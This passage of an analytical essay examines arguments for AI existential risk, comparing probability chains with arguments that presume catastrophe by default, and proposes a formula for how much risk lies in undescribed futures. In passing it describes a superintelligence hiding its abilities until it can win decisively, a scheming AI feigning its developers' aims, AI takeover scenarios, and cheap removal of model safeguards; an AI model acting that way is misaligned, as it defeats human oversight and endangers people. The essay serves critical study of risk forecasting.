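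The commenter 1a3orn objected that Harms had read the second stage too narrowly. Harms had criticized reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's answers, but Bentham's Bulldog seemed to be using the term for current alignment methods in general. Harms conceded that his argument might be too narrow, though another commenter thought his reading was reasonable. If the second stage includes every current method, 70% is easier to defend there, but less is left to justify 70% in the third.

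Harms also names some missing routes: people could use an obedient AI to commit some horrific act, a single power-hungry system could take over even if the vast majority were aligned, people could lose control gradually, and there are unknown unknowns. Bentham's Bulldog did give a separate estimate of about 8% for AI being used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. If that doesn't overlap with the 2.6%, his total is between 10% and 11%, and about three-quarters of it comes from outside the five stages.

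The lone rogue system is harder to dismiss, because it is a case of misaligned AI taking over. Bentham's Bulldog's figures imply an 82% chance that people build superintelligent agents and one of the two alignment stages succeeds. If a rogue system took over in 2% of those futures, his 2.6% estimate would rise to 4.2%. He could answer that alignment hasn't succeeded if even one such system exists, but then his figures for those stages have to allow for that possibility.

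Harms also gives an example of the opposite mistake. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it every year. If someone picks a 99% chance of survival for each year because it sounds reasonable, the result is a 63% chance that everyone dies. He offers this as a bad argument, even though its conclusion is closer to his own view than 2.6% is.

He comes closer to making the mistake when he discusses the fourth stage. For a near miss to save humanity, he says, the AI has to be scary, people have to notice, they have to band together, they have to win, and they have to ban the technology more or less permanently. He then recalls Bentham's Bulldog's remark about giving every stage an 80% chance. Five such chances multiply to 33%, which would raise the final risk from 2.6% to 4.4%. But these steps are closely linked, since an AI frightening enough to unite governments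 would be hard to overlook. Giving each step a separate chance can therefore make the safeguard look too weak, in the same way that it can make a catastrophe look too unlikely.

One commenter replied that if doom requires many things to be true, survival requires only one to be false. This is correct about the five stages, but it doesn't answer Harms's point about the fourth, because a single way out can still have several requirements.

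### From cars to AI forecasts

None of the experiments described here involved forecasts of AI catastrophe. The tendency to assign too little probability to "other" when starting from a short list is the finding most likely to apply to such forecasts, because availability (how easily possibilities come to mind) should matter at least as much for events that nobody has experienced. The size of the effect is much less clear.

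Suppose Carlsmith's one or two points were too low by the same factor as the estimates in the car experiment. Dividing them by the mechanics' 35% would give about 3 to 6 points, and dividing them by the students' 19% would give about 5 to 11, so his total would be between 8% and 16%. But the experimenters had removed major causes, while Carlsmith tried to include the major routes and asked reviewers to criticize the result. If his list is missing only minor routes, a correction taken from the car experiment would be much too large.

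A large "other" entry can still be too small if the list leaves out enough. The mechanics gave "other" 21.5%, which was less than half of what it should have been. So although "other scenarios" had the highest median in the 2020 survey of AI researchers, at 20%, this doesn't show that the researchers avoided undercounting what the list omitted.

Researchers could test this by giving two groups of AI forecasters different versions of the same list. The first group's list would name gradual disempowerment as a scenario, and the second group would have to include it under "other". If the second group's "other" wasn't larger than the first group's by the share the first group gave to gradual disempowerment, the second group would be making the same mistake as the students. Researchers could also show one group a list of routes to catastrophe and another a list of ways to avoid it, then ask both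 for the total risk. These tests would measure how much a forecast depends on the list, but they couldn't show which forecast was right.

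## Arguments that presume catastrophe by default

In default-presumption arguments, catastrophe is the expected outcome unless something specific prevents it, so they need no extra term for unlisted routes. These arguments still have premises, some explained in detail and others supported only by an analogy or the word "default".

### The second species

People control the world more than any other species does, largely because intelligence lets them run complex societies and use advanced technology. *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) builds its argument on this. If AI systems become better than people at the tasks that give people control, and don't want to obey them, humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem.

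Ngo claims a "significant chance" that four premises all hold if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. He gives no number.

| Premise | What Ngo says would bring it about | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People build AI much more intelligent than themselves | AI systems copy themselves, learn from each other and improve their successors | Which methods developers use |
| 2. These systems are autonomous agents with large-scale goals | Many kinds of training reward goal-directed behavior, and some goals grow in scope | Which goals |
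| 3. Their goals conflict with human ones | Human desires are complex, and the tools for shaping AI goals are inadequate | How any particular bad goal arises |
| 4. They gain control of humanity's future | Superhuman intelligence, technology and coordination | What they actually do |

When Ngo restates his premises in the conclusion, only the third includes the words "by default". He supports it by arguing that developers lack a reliable method, rather than by describing a process that produces a bad goal. Similarly, someone can predict that a blindfolded archer will miss the bull's-eye without saying where the arrow will land. That prediction is alarming only if most of the places the arrow could land are dangerous.

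A premise that names a mechanism can still be uncertain. Ngo is most confident in premise 1, followed by 4, 3 and 2, assuming in each case that the lower-numbered premises hold. He worries that he relied too much on human psychology in arguing about AI goals.

Since each premise is conditional on the ones before it, a reader could give each of the four a probability and multiply them. The result would be an ordinary chain of conditional probabilities, which would leave out some routes to catastrophe. Ngo says his argument doesn't cover every existential risk from AI, and mentions misuse and harmful changes to society, such as a concentration of economic power. He doesn't presume catastrophe if one of his premises is false.

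### A narrow target

In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Nate Soares (2022) says he thinks that most possible outcomes are ruin and that survival is the small target humanity would have to hit. He was replying to people who kept asking how he could be so confident of catastrophe, which they saw as the small target. He thinks ruin is more than 90% likely "in our lifetimes". He lists what has to go right for humanity to survive, and says that the list is incomplete.

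| Area | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The state of the world | Some feasible use of early AGI would stop the world from being destroyed. A leading organization knows of this plan and accepts it. That organization has enough time, probably because it is years ahead or because its rivals are cautious. No government gets in the way. |
| Technical alignment | Alignment researchers have a central role in building AGI. They foresee every lethal problem in time to solve it. They work on the problems productively. Their work adds up without a long sequence of steps, or they have plenty of time. They can do much of it without an AGI to study, or the world avoids deploying a misaligned one until they finish. |
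| Inside the organizations | The teams that first get AGI care about alignment in the right way. Their managers can tell real solutions from fake ones. Their staff can detect warning signs. The team doesn't split up and spread the technology. Nobody leaks it during development. Nobody leaks important insights earlier. |

That makes 15 conditions. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be 21%, which would put the risk of ruin at 79%. For the risk to exceed 90%, their chances would have to average below about 86%.

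Soares doesn't do this calculation, because the conditions are correlated. A world competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. He therefore concedes that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He considers that chance small, citing the US government's response to COVID-19, which included a ban on private testing.

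Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an 8% chance that humanity becomes far more competent about AI. Each condition then has a 99% chance, and otherwise each has a 60% chance. All 15 hold in about 7% of futures:

0.08 × 0.99¹⁵ + 0.92 × 0.6¹⁵ ≈ 0.069

The risk of ruin is 93%. Adding ten more conditions to the list would raise it by less than a percentage point, but raising the chance of competence from 8% to 30% would lower it to 74%. The long list makes his figure look better supported than it is, since most of the support comes from one judgment about how people will behave.

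Soares counts a future as ruined if the conditions aren't met, without describing the ruin. He makes few exceptions. One is a future in which people first learn to run copies of human minds on computers. He also allows that a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run organization, so not every condition is strictly necessary.

A commenter called titotal objected that the argument depends on a premise Soares hadn't stated, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. If rogue systems failed in a fifth of the ruined futures in the example, the risk would fall from 93% to 74%. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise by arguing that evolution never selected human brains for scientific ability, so machines could far exceed them. He also pointed out that Go programs went from first beating a professional to always winning in about a year.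 The premise might well be true, but readers of the original list couldn't have disputed a premise it left out.

Misuse isn't in the 90% either. Soares expects the remaining dangers to be much more manageable if people get past all the other obstacles.

### How strong a default is

The philosopher David Chalmers once asked whether anyone had written down the argument for AI catastrophe with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). As the title suggests, he thinks that people's real reasons are many separate pieces of evidence and not a neat deduction. His premises concern AI that can reason about all the hard sciences at least roughly as well as people can:

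1. As a strong default, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and don't value human survival for its own sake.
2. As a strong default, they won't value it.
3. As a strong default, developers will soon make them capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or global coordination are very unlikely to come first, then premises 1 to 3 make it very likely that early systems will kill everyone.
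5. Such breakthroughs are very unlikely to come first.

The first three premises assume no breakthrough has happened. "Early" means within five years of when a developer could build such a system within a year.

Bensinger gives a mechanism for each of the three defaults. For the first, he argues that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and fewer rivals, and that people use resources and could become rivals. For the second, he argues that possible minds vary enormously and that nobody knows how to give an AI even the few values that would make it safe. For the third, he notes that other groups soon matched GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and argues that even if the first developers are careful, others won't be. He doesn't commit to a specific way an AI would kill people. He cites passages that mention nanotechnology, but his premises don't depend on any particular method.

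If premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 each have a 90% chance, conditional on the others considered so far, the chance that all four hold is only 66%. To make it 90%, each needs about 97%. Bensinger anticipates the objection that three strong defaults might not add up to "very likely". One of his replies is to stipulate that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. This secures premise 4 but makes the first three harder to support, because they now require evidence for something like 97% rather than just for "usually".

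Like the product of any chain of premises, the 66% leaves out catastrophes that happen even though a premise is false. Bensinger mentions one example. Researchers might make a breakthrough in alignment, which would falsify premise 5, but it might not be enough to prevent catastrophe.

He also expects that many of the difficulties of alignment will be ones nobody has noticed. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), he explains that complex software usually goes wrong in ways its developers didn't expect, and that pleasant surprises are much rarer. Carlsmith drew nearly the opposite lesson from surprise when he lowered his probabilities because specific visions of the future tend to be wrong, but he was thinking of surprises in the forecast rather than in the engineering.

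Bensinger gives a more abstract version of the presumption in the same post. If someone picked a plan at random from all those that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, he thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, since most such plans would include gathering resources and removing threats. This matters only if AI resembles a random plan. He argues that current methods will produce something closer to a random plan than to one written by a civilization of brilliant humans, but admits in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation.

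He doesn't treat the number of things that must go right as decisive by itself. NASA's rocket launches usually succeed, even though each requires many things to go right at once.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" about how the future will unfold from "easy calls" about where it will end up. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

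1. Engineers grow AI systems by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, without understanding the result.
2. Training therefore gives the systems drives that nobody chose. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provided energy, and people went on to invent sucralose, which provides none.
3. The systems pursue these drives persistently and use resources that people need, without any malice.
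4. In a conflict with a superintelligence, humanity would lose.

The first three steps describe mechanisms but not the resulting drives. The fourth relies heavily on comparisons. The book includes a story of an AI takeover, but *Resources for Part II*, on its companion site, says the story isn't a prediction. It explains that a few plausible choices make any particular path very unlikely, while many paths lead to the same outcome. In a probability chain based on the story, the product would be tiny and almost all the risk would be in the remainder.

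Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two of the book's comparisons. We can predict that a lottery ticket will almost certainly lose without knowing which numbers will come up, and that an ice cube in hot water will melt without tracing its molecules. In both cases we can calculate the proportion of outcomes that end the same way, from the number of possible tickets or from the laws of physics.

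The comparison with chess is closer to AI, because it involves an opponent. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts the chess program Stockfish at about 3,700 on the Elo rating scale, compared with a human record of 2,882. A player rated d points below an opponent can expect this score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

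For a gap of 818 points, the formula gives 0.009, or less than one point in a hundred games. The calculation requires no knowledge of the moves.

Predicting that Stockfish will win without knowing its moves still requires a lot of other knowledge. The rules define winning and make one side's win the other's loss, and everyone knows Stockfish's goal. An article published by the Future of Life Institute explains that a person's best prediction of a strong program's next move is whichever move leads to a win. That prediction is useless to someone who doesn't know what winning means for the program. The players also start from equal positions, and their ratings come from a long record of games.

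Applying the Stockfish comparison to AI first requires showing that people and AI would be opponents. The prediction about Stockfish starts from a known aim, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) says that trying to name a superintelligence's ultimate aims in advance seems hopeless. MIRI instead claims that nearly all aims lead an AI to want more resources and control. Thorstad disputes the same claim in Carlsmith's argument.

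These arguments also have to show that an AI's victory would be fatal, because an AI could get what it wanted and still leave people alive with a small share of the Earth. MIRI counters that people depend on air, water and sunlight that an AI could use for something else, and that waste heat from rapidly growing industry could make the planet uninhabitable within months.

The starting position matters as well. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that AlphaZero, another superhuman chess program, would play about 2,000 points worse without its queen, so a grandmaster should reliably beat it. A new AI might begin with a similar handicap, because people control the factories, armies and power stations. But a chess program can't hide from its opponent that they are playing, whereas MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can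 win decisively. MIRI also points out that the real world offers far more possible moves than a chessboard. Both differences favor the AI, but there is no record of past conflicts of this kind from which to calculate how the advantages and handicaps balance.

Finally, chess has two players, while the future might contain many AI systems. Bensinger argues that having many wouldn't make humans much safer. If one system could kill everyone, the others would have no reason to stop it unless they valued human survival, and if no single system could do it, several might cooperate.

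The chess comparison supports only the claim that humanity would lose *if* there were a conflict. Supposing it would lose 99% of the time, the risk from this route is 94% if the chance of conflict is 95%, and just under 20% if the chance is 20%. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less persuaded that it would decide to. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively, and that estimate depends on the earlier steps about goals as much as on the claim that humanity would lose.

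Predictions that seem easy can still be wrong. The book offers this as a reason for hope and gives the example of Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

### Danger without a rogue system

Many people find it implausible that AI will escape human control, and conclude that it poses no existential risk. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks this is a mistake, because the basic danger is the power that superintelligence confers, whoever or whatever uses it. His argument also has premises, the first of which he assumes for the sake of discussion:

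1. Someone builds superintelligence.
2. Nature permits a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap and easy to make and could end humanity or kill over 90% of people. Bostrom calls this the vulnerable world hypothesis.
3. Superintelligence makes such a recipe much faster to discover and easier to use.
4. Safeguards in individual AI systems don't prevent this, because other people build systems without them or remove them.
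5. Someone uses the recipe before institutions have adapted.

Nielsen says most about the fourth and fifth. He argues that unrestricted systems are easier to build than restricted ones, because understanding reality is a clear target for developers, while people will always disagree about which knowledge an AI should withhold. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's finding that removing a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons cost a few hundred dollars. As evidence that some people would use a recipe, he describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed people with sarin gas in the 1990s while trying to bring about the apocalypse. He adds that ordinary competition for power could be just as dangerous.

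Nielsen stops naming a route at his second premise, where he makes a claim about what nature permits instead of listing technologies. He considers a few candidates, including engineered viruses and "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules are mirror images of the normal ones, but says that nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin. The AI could be perfectly obedient throughout such a catastrophe, so Carlsmith's third and fourth premises could both be false, and Carlsmith would exclude most such cases as misuse. Nielsen treats a takeover by rogue AI as just another example of a vulnerable world.

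Nielsen gives no probability and presumes less than Soares does. He thinks the best skeptical reply is that humanity has usually dealt with new dangers as they appeared, as it did with the hole in the ozone layer, and will do so again with superintelligence to help. That reply relies on safeguards that nobody has designed yet, much as Nielsen's argument relies on a weapon that nobody has invented. Doubts about an untested weapon can be wrong, as when Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen expects the skeptic to be right in the short term but fears that capabilities may later jump too quickly for institutions to keep up.

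### Where the undescribed futures go

Readers can restate any of these arguments as a chain. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, for example, reduces Yudkowsky and Soares's book to three steps: people are on course to build superhuman AI, it will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure it uses that power for good. Chains also leave out details, such as the method of takeover in Carlsmith's fifth premise. The two kinds of argument differ in how much their authors describe and in what they assume about the details they leave out.

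Let a be the share of futures that reach catastrophe by a described route, and b the share that avoid it in a described way. Let d be the risk of catastrophe in all other futures. Then:

P(catastrophe) = a + d(1 − a − b)

A chain without an allowance sets d to zero. Soares comes close to setting it to one. If a is 5% and b is 25%, the choice of d determines most of the answer:

| Risk in undescribed futures (d) | Total risk |
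|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 75% |

Two people could agree about every future anyone has described and still give estimates of 5% and 75%. In this example, an allowance of one or two percentage points, like Carlsmith's, would correspond to a d of about 1.4% to 2.9%.

Jack Rabuck, whom Bensinger quotes, noticed a disagreement of this kind in a four-hour interview with Yudkowsky. The interviewer seemed to think that human extinction requires an unbroken chain of events, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to think that survival does. In another exchange that Bensinger quotes, Yudkowsky comes close to giving a value for d. He says that the more fallible every argument about the future seems, the more one should expect the Solar System to end up in a random arrangement, and that almost no random arrangement contains humans. He offers this as an aid to intuition,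 not a complete argument.

A d of 100% doesn't guarantee a high estimate, because the total can't exceed 1 − b. To put the risk above 90%, Soares also has to believe that the described ways of surviving have a combined chance of less than 10%, and that belief depends on his premises about alignment, organizations and human competence.

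## Whether a presumption handles unknown routes more honestly

The formula near the end of the previous section covers both probability chains and default-presumption arguments. The letters change here: d is now the probability of the catastrophes an author has described, s is the probability of the described ways of surviving, and u is the probability of everything else, so the three add up to 100%. The share of u that ends in catastrophe is r. Then:

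P(catastrophe) = d + r × u

Suppose d is 5%, s is 60% and u is 35%. Publishing a bare chain sets r to zero and gives 5%. Fully presuming catastrophe sets r to one and gives 40%. These are the lower and upper bounds that Dung wants to combine. The next table keeps d at 5% and varies the other two quantities.

| Share of futures left undescribed (u) | r = 5% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 10% | 14% |
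| 35% | 6.8% | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| 70% | 8.5% | 40% | 68% |

The value of r has little effect on the estimates of people who think they can picture most of the ways the future might go, but it determines nearly the whole estimate for people who think most of the future is unclear.

The right value of r also depends on what an author has already described. Suppose that of 1,000 futures, 50 are described catastrophes, 600 are described survivals and 350 are neither. If 70 of the 350 end in catastrophe, r is 20% and the total risk is 12%. If someone then describes a new way of surviving that covers 100 of the 350, the same 70 catastrophes are among only 250 undescribed futures, so r rises to 28% while the total stays at 12%. If someone instead describes a route that accounts for 40 of the 70 catastrophes, d rises to 9% and r falls to about 10%, but the total is still 12%.

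Ord and colleagues correct estimates for the chance that the argument behind them is flawed. They take that chance to be small, so the correction barely changes a moderately high estimate. But undescribed futures can matter for an estimate of any size if they make up a third or more of the total.

### What presuming catastrophe gets right

Setting r = 0 assumes that humanity avoids catastrophe in every future the author hasn't described, which few people would defend if asked directly. A bare chain sets r to 0 without any argument for it, and a reader who sees a risk of 5% may assume that somebody has checked the other 95%.

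A presumption also avoids one kind of false precision. Multiplying six rough figures can produce 5.1%, and the decimal place makes the list behind it look more complete than it is. Someone who says only that catastrophe is the likely result does not claim that precision.

Another argument is that ignorance itself should make people worry. Ben Garfinkel, who posts on the EA Forum as bgarfinkel, observes that people seem most concerned about the risks that are hardest to analyze. When they first hear of a possible threat to humanity, they might reasonably give it a 10% chance of being catastrophic by default. If they could then study it properly, they would have about a 90% chance of ending up less worried. Concern about extinction from climate change can fall because researchers have models and historical evidence to study, while concern about misaligned AI stays where it started because there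 is much less to study.

Garfinkel thinks this attitude is coherent even if the risk would turn out to be small. Suppose a full understanding of AI would lead someone to put the risk at 1% in nine cases out of ten and at 91% in the tenth. Until then, they should put it at 10% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%), even though they will probably lower it later. Setting r to zero because most scares come to nothing ignores the tenth case. However, the same reasoning supports an r of about 10%, far below 100%.

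### What a short argument hides

Writers who presume catastrophe seldom state or defend a value for r. Garfinkel notices the effect of this in conversation, where people who are very worried about AI sometimes ask how the world would look different if AI weren't going to kill everyone, as though the risk were near 50% until evidence lowered it. Others, including Garfinkel, start from a low figure and expect arguments for raising it. Because evidence about AI can change people's estimates only so much, those estimates depend largely on where they start.

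*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 22 forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the skeptical group at 0.12%. Suppose that both groups had given described catastrophes 0.1% and left 35% of futures undescribed. Then r, the chance of catastrophe in an undescribed future, would have to be 57% for the concerned group and about one in 1,750 for the skeptics. The real groups may have disagreed about the described routes too, but different values of r could produce the whole gap, and neither group had to state its r.

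A short statement can also contain several steps. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* quotes Yudkowsky's claim in *Time* magazine that the most likely result of building superhumanly smart AI, in anything like current circumstances, is that everyone dies. The essay responds that most such scenarios rely on compounding assumptions. Yudkowsky's claim needs at least four: that the AI's aims conflict with human survival, that nothing stops it early, that it can defeat humanity, and that its victory leaves nobody alive. If each has an 85% chance given the ones before, all four hold 52% of the time. That would be enough for "most likely", but Yudkowsky also calls it "the obvious thing that would happen", which suggests a much higher probability. Estimating each step would have made him choose between the two.

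Under full presumption, where r is one, the estimate equals 1 − s, so it depends only on the described ways of surviving. Oddly, a critic could refute every described route to catastrophe without lowering the estimate, because the probability would move from d to u and still count as catastrophe. Carlsmith's suspicion that specific visions of the future are usually wrong lowers the product of a chain, but it wouldn't change an estimate made under full presumption. With a bare chain, refuting every described way of surviving wouldn't raise the estimate.

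The undescribed futures contain unlisted safeguards as well as unlisted routes to catastrophe. An author who thinks people are bad at foreseeing how AI could go wrong should expect them to miss ways it could go right too. To justify a high r, the author has to explain why the surprises would mostly be bad.

### Few outcomes suit humans

One explanation, from Soares, is that survival is a small target. On this view, few of the many goals an AI could have are compatible with human life, so the AI will probably have an incompatible one unless there is a strong reason to expect otherwise.

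"Most" has no meaning until someone decides how to count. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If two random points on the circle fix the chord, the answer is 1/3.
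- If a random point along a radius fixes it, with the chord at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If a random point inside the circle is its midpoint, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats all its options as equally likely, and nothing in the question favors one method over another. The claim that most goals are deadly likewise requires a measure, a rule for how much weight each set of goals gets. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have almost any goal, doesn't supply one, because it concerns which agents could exist and leaves open which ones developers are likely to build. *Counting Arguments and AI* accepts the thesis in its basic form but rejects the conclusion that doom is inevitable.

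*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) criticizes a related argument about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to gain power. That argument starts from the premise that a schemer could have many different goals, while an AI that isn't scheming must have benign ones. In a comment, Belrose asks how anyone has found a non-arbitrary measure on the space of minds, and suggests that systems trained on similar data might converge on similar values, as unrelated species sometimes evolve similar bodies.

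A commenter on *Counting arguments in AI safety* gave a good answer to the paradox. They argued that even if people disagree about the measure, almost any measure gives friendly goals a tiny share unless someone builds very specific information into it. The three answers to the chord problem differ, but they all lie between 1/4 and 1/2. Similarly, if every reasonable way of counting put friendly goals below one in a million, it would hardly matter which was correct.

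The post's author replied with an example from biology. Of all the possible DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among such animals, because evolution doesn't pick DNA at random. Similarly, in machine learning, a huge number of mathematical functions fit any set of training data, and nearly all of them give nonsense on new inputs, but trained networks often do well on new inputs because training favors simple functions. The risk depends on how hard it is to set up a process that selects for not killing people, which nobody knows yet.

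The two positions are closer than they look. The commenter gave some illustrative odds. A random superintelligent network has practically no chance of being friendly, but the chance might be about 20% if developers start from a model already trained on human text, and perhaps 50% after further training. He therefore accepts the counting argument and still reaches even odds, because his estimate depends almost entirely on his judgment of what training does. The post's author agrees that counting provides some evidence and is a reason not to assume that an AI will be friendly, but holds that it can't support an r near one without a separate argument that training fails.

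Moreover, this count applies only where an AI with unchosen goals decides what happens. Many undescribed futures may contain no such AI.

### An adversary with better ideas

The comparison with chess suggests another reason for a high r. If people can't foresee a superintelligent opponent's moves, their inability to describe a route to catastrophe is poor evidence that the opponent couldn't find one.

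This is persuasive about futures that contain such an opponent. To see how much it contributes to r, let q be the share of undescribed futures in which a hostile AI is far more capable than people. Let w be the chance of catastrophe in those futures, and v the chance in the rest. Then:

r = q × w + (1 − q) × v

If w is 95% and v is 5%, q must be 80% for r to be 77%. If q is 20%, r is 23%, and the risk in the running example falls from 32% to 13%. Making the opponent stronger can raise w by at most five points, so r depends mainly on q.

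There is also a reason to expect q to be low. Authors of both kinds most often describe the danger as a hostile AI that outclasses humanity. A takeover by such an AI can satisfy a broad step such as Carlsmith's fifth premise even if its method is unimaginable, so its probability belongs in d and should not be counted again in r. The cases left in u are more likely to involve weaker systems, several systems in balance, obedient systems that people misuse, or nothing much happening. Defending a high q would require identifying hostile systems that the chain's steps don't cover.

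If AI can invent attacks that people can't foresee, AI that people control might invent equally unforeseen defenses. The argument from superior ability therefore favors catastrophe only after someone has shown that the uncontrolled systems will be more capable than the controlled ones.

### A lengthening list of dangers

People who study AI risk have kept describing routes that earlier lists left out or barely mentioned, such as gradual disempowerment. These additions suggest, but don't prove, that many more routes remain undescribed.

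That inference doesn't account for what people were searching for. Suppose the undescribed futures fall into 100 equally likely kinds, of which ten end in catastrophe, and researchers who look only for catastrophes find five. All of their discoveries are catastrophes, but r was 10% when they started, and it is about 5% among the 95 kinds still undescribed. To learn about r, they would need to search as hard for unexpected ways of surviving and compare the two totals. The five discoveries do show that an initial estimate of 2% was too low, since at least five of the original 100 kinds are catastrophic, but they don't support an estimate of 90%.

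*Critical Review of The Precipice* offers a different reason for restraint, the very long history of people predicting the end of the world or of civilization. Their poor record is a good reason to check such claims carefully. But a failed prediction is mainly evidence about the route it described, so it bears on d more than on r. Humanity has survived many technologies whose effects it didn't foresee, which is better evidence for a low r if powerful AI resembles those technologies.

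### Presuming that things will be fine

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, that nobody foresaw what fire, the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and that nobody can foresee what AI will do. He recommends "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. On this view, existential risk from AI is a distant possibility, like any other future, and he thinks society should "take the plunge". He still supports work on alignment and has funded some.

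Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". Alexander considers three ways to make Cowen's argument work.

The first uses a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has wiped out humanity, so the next one probably won't either. Alexander answers that a more intelligent species has succeeded its predecessor about a dozen times, and wiped it out each time. He offers this to show how easily someone can produce the opposite base rate, not as his own estimate. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability by adding one to the number of times something happened, adding two to the number of cases, and dividing the first by the second. It gives a 1%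 chance of disaster from the inventions (1/102) and 93% from the species (13/14). As values of r in the running example, these give total risks of about 5% and 38%, nearly the whole range between a bare chain and a full presumption. Choosing between them requires an argument about what AI resembles, and Alexander says Cowen hasn't given one.

The second treats extinction as one possibility among many. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, might want to buy uranium, or might be long dead. Counting these possibilities doesn't give the risk, because they aren't equally likely or equally specific. This is the same mistake as counting goals without a measure. Someone who lists 100 possibilities, with the aliens killing everyone in only one, would put the risk at 1% and could halve it by listing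 another 100 harmless ones. A pessimist could raise it by listing 100 ways for the aliens to kill people.

The third assumes that a claim without proof has zero probability. Alexander compares this to doctors who found no studies on whether the new coronavirus could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence it could, although there was also no evidence that it couldn't. A bare chain relies on the same assumption if its author sets r to zero just because no one has demonstrated another route.

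Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty is to say 50%, as one might for a meaningless question like "are bloxors greeblic?" Setting r to 50% would give a risk of 22.5% in the running example. But the rule's result depends on how someone divides the possibilities. Splitting the undescribed futures equally among "extinction", "permanent loss of control" and "survival" would make r two-thirds, while splitting them equally among "extinction", "survival with AI in charge" and "survival with people in charge" might make it one-third. Alexander doesn't use the rule for his own estimate of 33%, which he says comes from thinking about the question at length.

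Cowen called the reply "a gross misrepresentation" in *Thursday assorted links* (2023). He said, among other things, that it ignored Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes. That would be a fair reason not to give r a value, but the result would then be a range from 5% to 40%, and "distant possibility" describes only the bottom of that range.

Refusing to assign any probabilities is hard. Another exchange under *Counting arguments in AI safety* concerned a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does, offered to someone whom the outcome can't affect. A person who accepts seems to have a probability, though strictly, accepting shows only that they give survival more than about one chance in 100 billion. The post's author admitted to being willing to bet at lopsided odds but reluctant to bet near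 even ones, which amounts to having a range of probabilities.

Cowen has a better argument for a low r than any of the three Alexander considers. He argues that destruction is easy to describe ("boom!") but it is hard to explain how a complicated society will hold together, so people who reason about the future from scratch grow more pessimistic the longer they talk. If he is right, authors describe catastrophes more completely than survivals, and survivals are overrepresented among the undescribed futures. That would justify an r below d / (d + s), the share of catastrophes among the described futures, which is about 8% in the running example. The main doubt is whether AI catastrophes are easy to describe. Gradual catastrophes took years to attract much attention, and an opponent's best moves might be impossible to describe.

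He also complained that Alexander had overlooked his central point, that powerful AI is coming anyway. He argues that continued stability isn't an option, and that if America slows down, China may not. This bears on what to do more than on r, since someone could agree with all of it and still think that half of the undescribed futures end in catastrophe. But r does need a value for each available choice, because a world that tries to stop AI has undescribed futures too. Cowen mentions some of the dangers of such a world, such as the end of American dominance and other existential risks that AI might have helped with, but doesn't estimate how they compare.

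### Burdens of proof

Some presumptions are rules for acting under uncertainty, not estimates of how likely an outcome is. A court presumes that a defendant is innocent because convicting an innocent person is so bad, even if most defendants are guilty. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price uses courts and hospitals to show that when one kind of error is worse than the other, one side should bear a heavier burden of proof. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set aside existential risk from AI should bear the heavier burden.

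A presumption that developers must demonstrate safety doesn't need a high r, so it can be reasonable even when a presumption that catastrophe will happen isn't. Price suggests the risk in commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk to the species. Even if d were zero, an AI project with 35% of its futures undescribed would meet that limit only if r were below about one in 3.5 million. By that standard, someone who puts r at 1% should make the same decision as someone who puts it at 90%.

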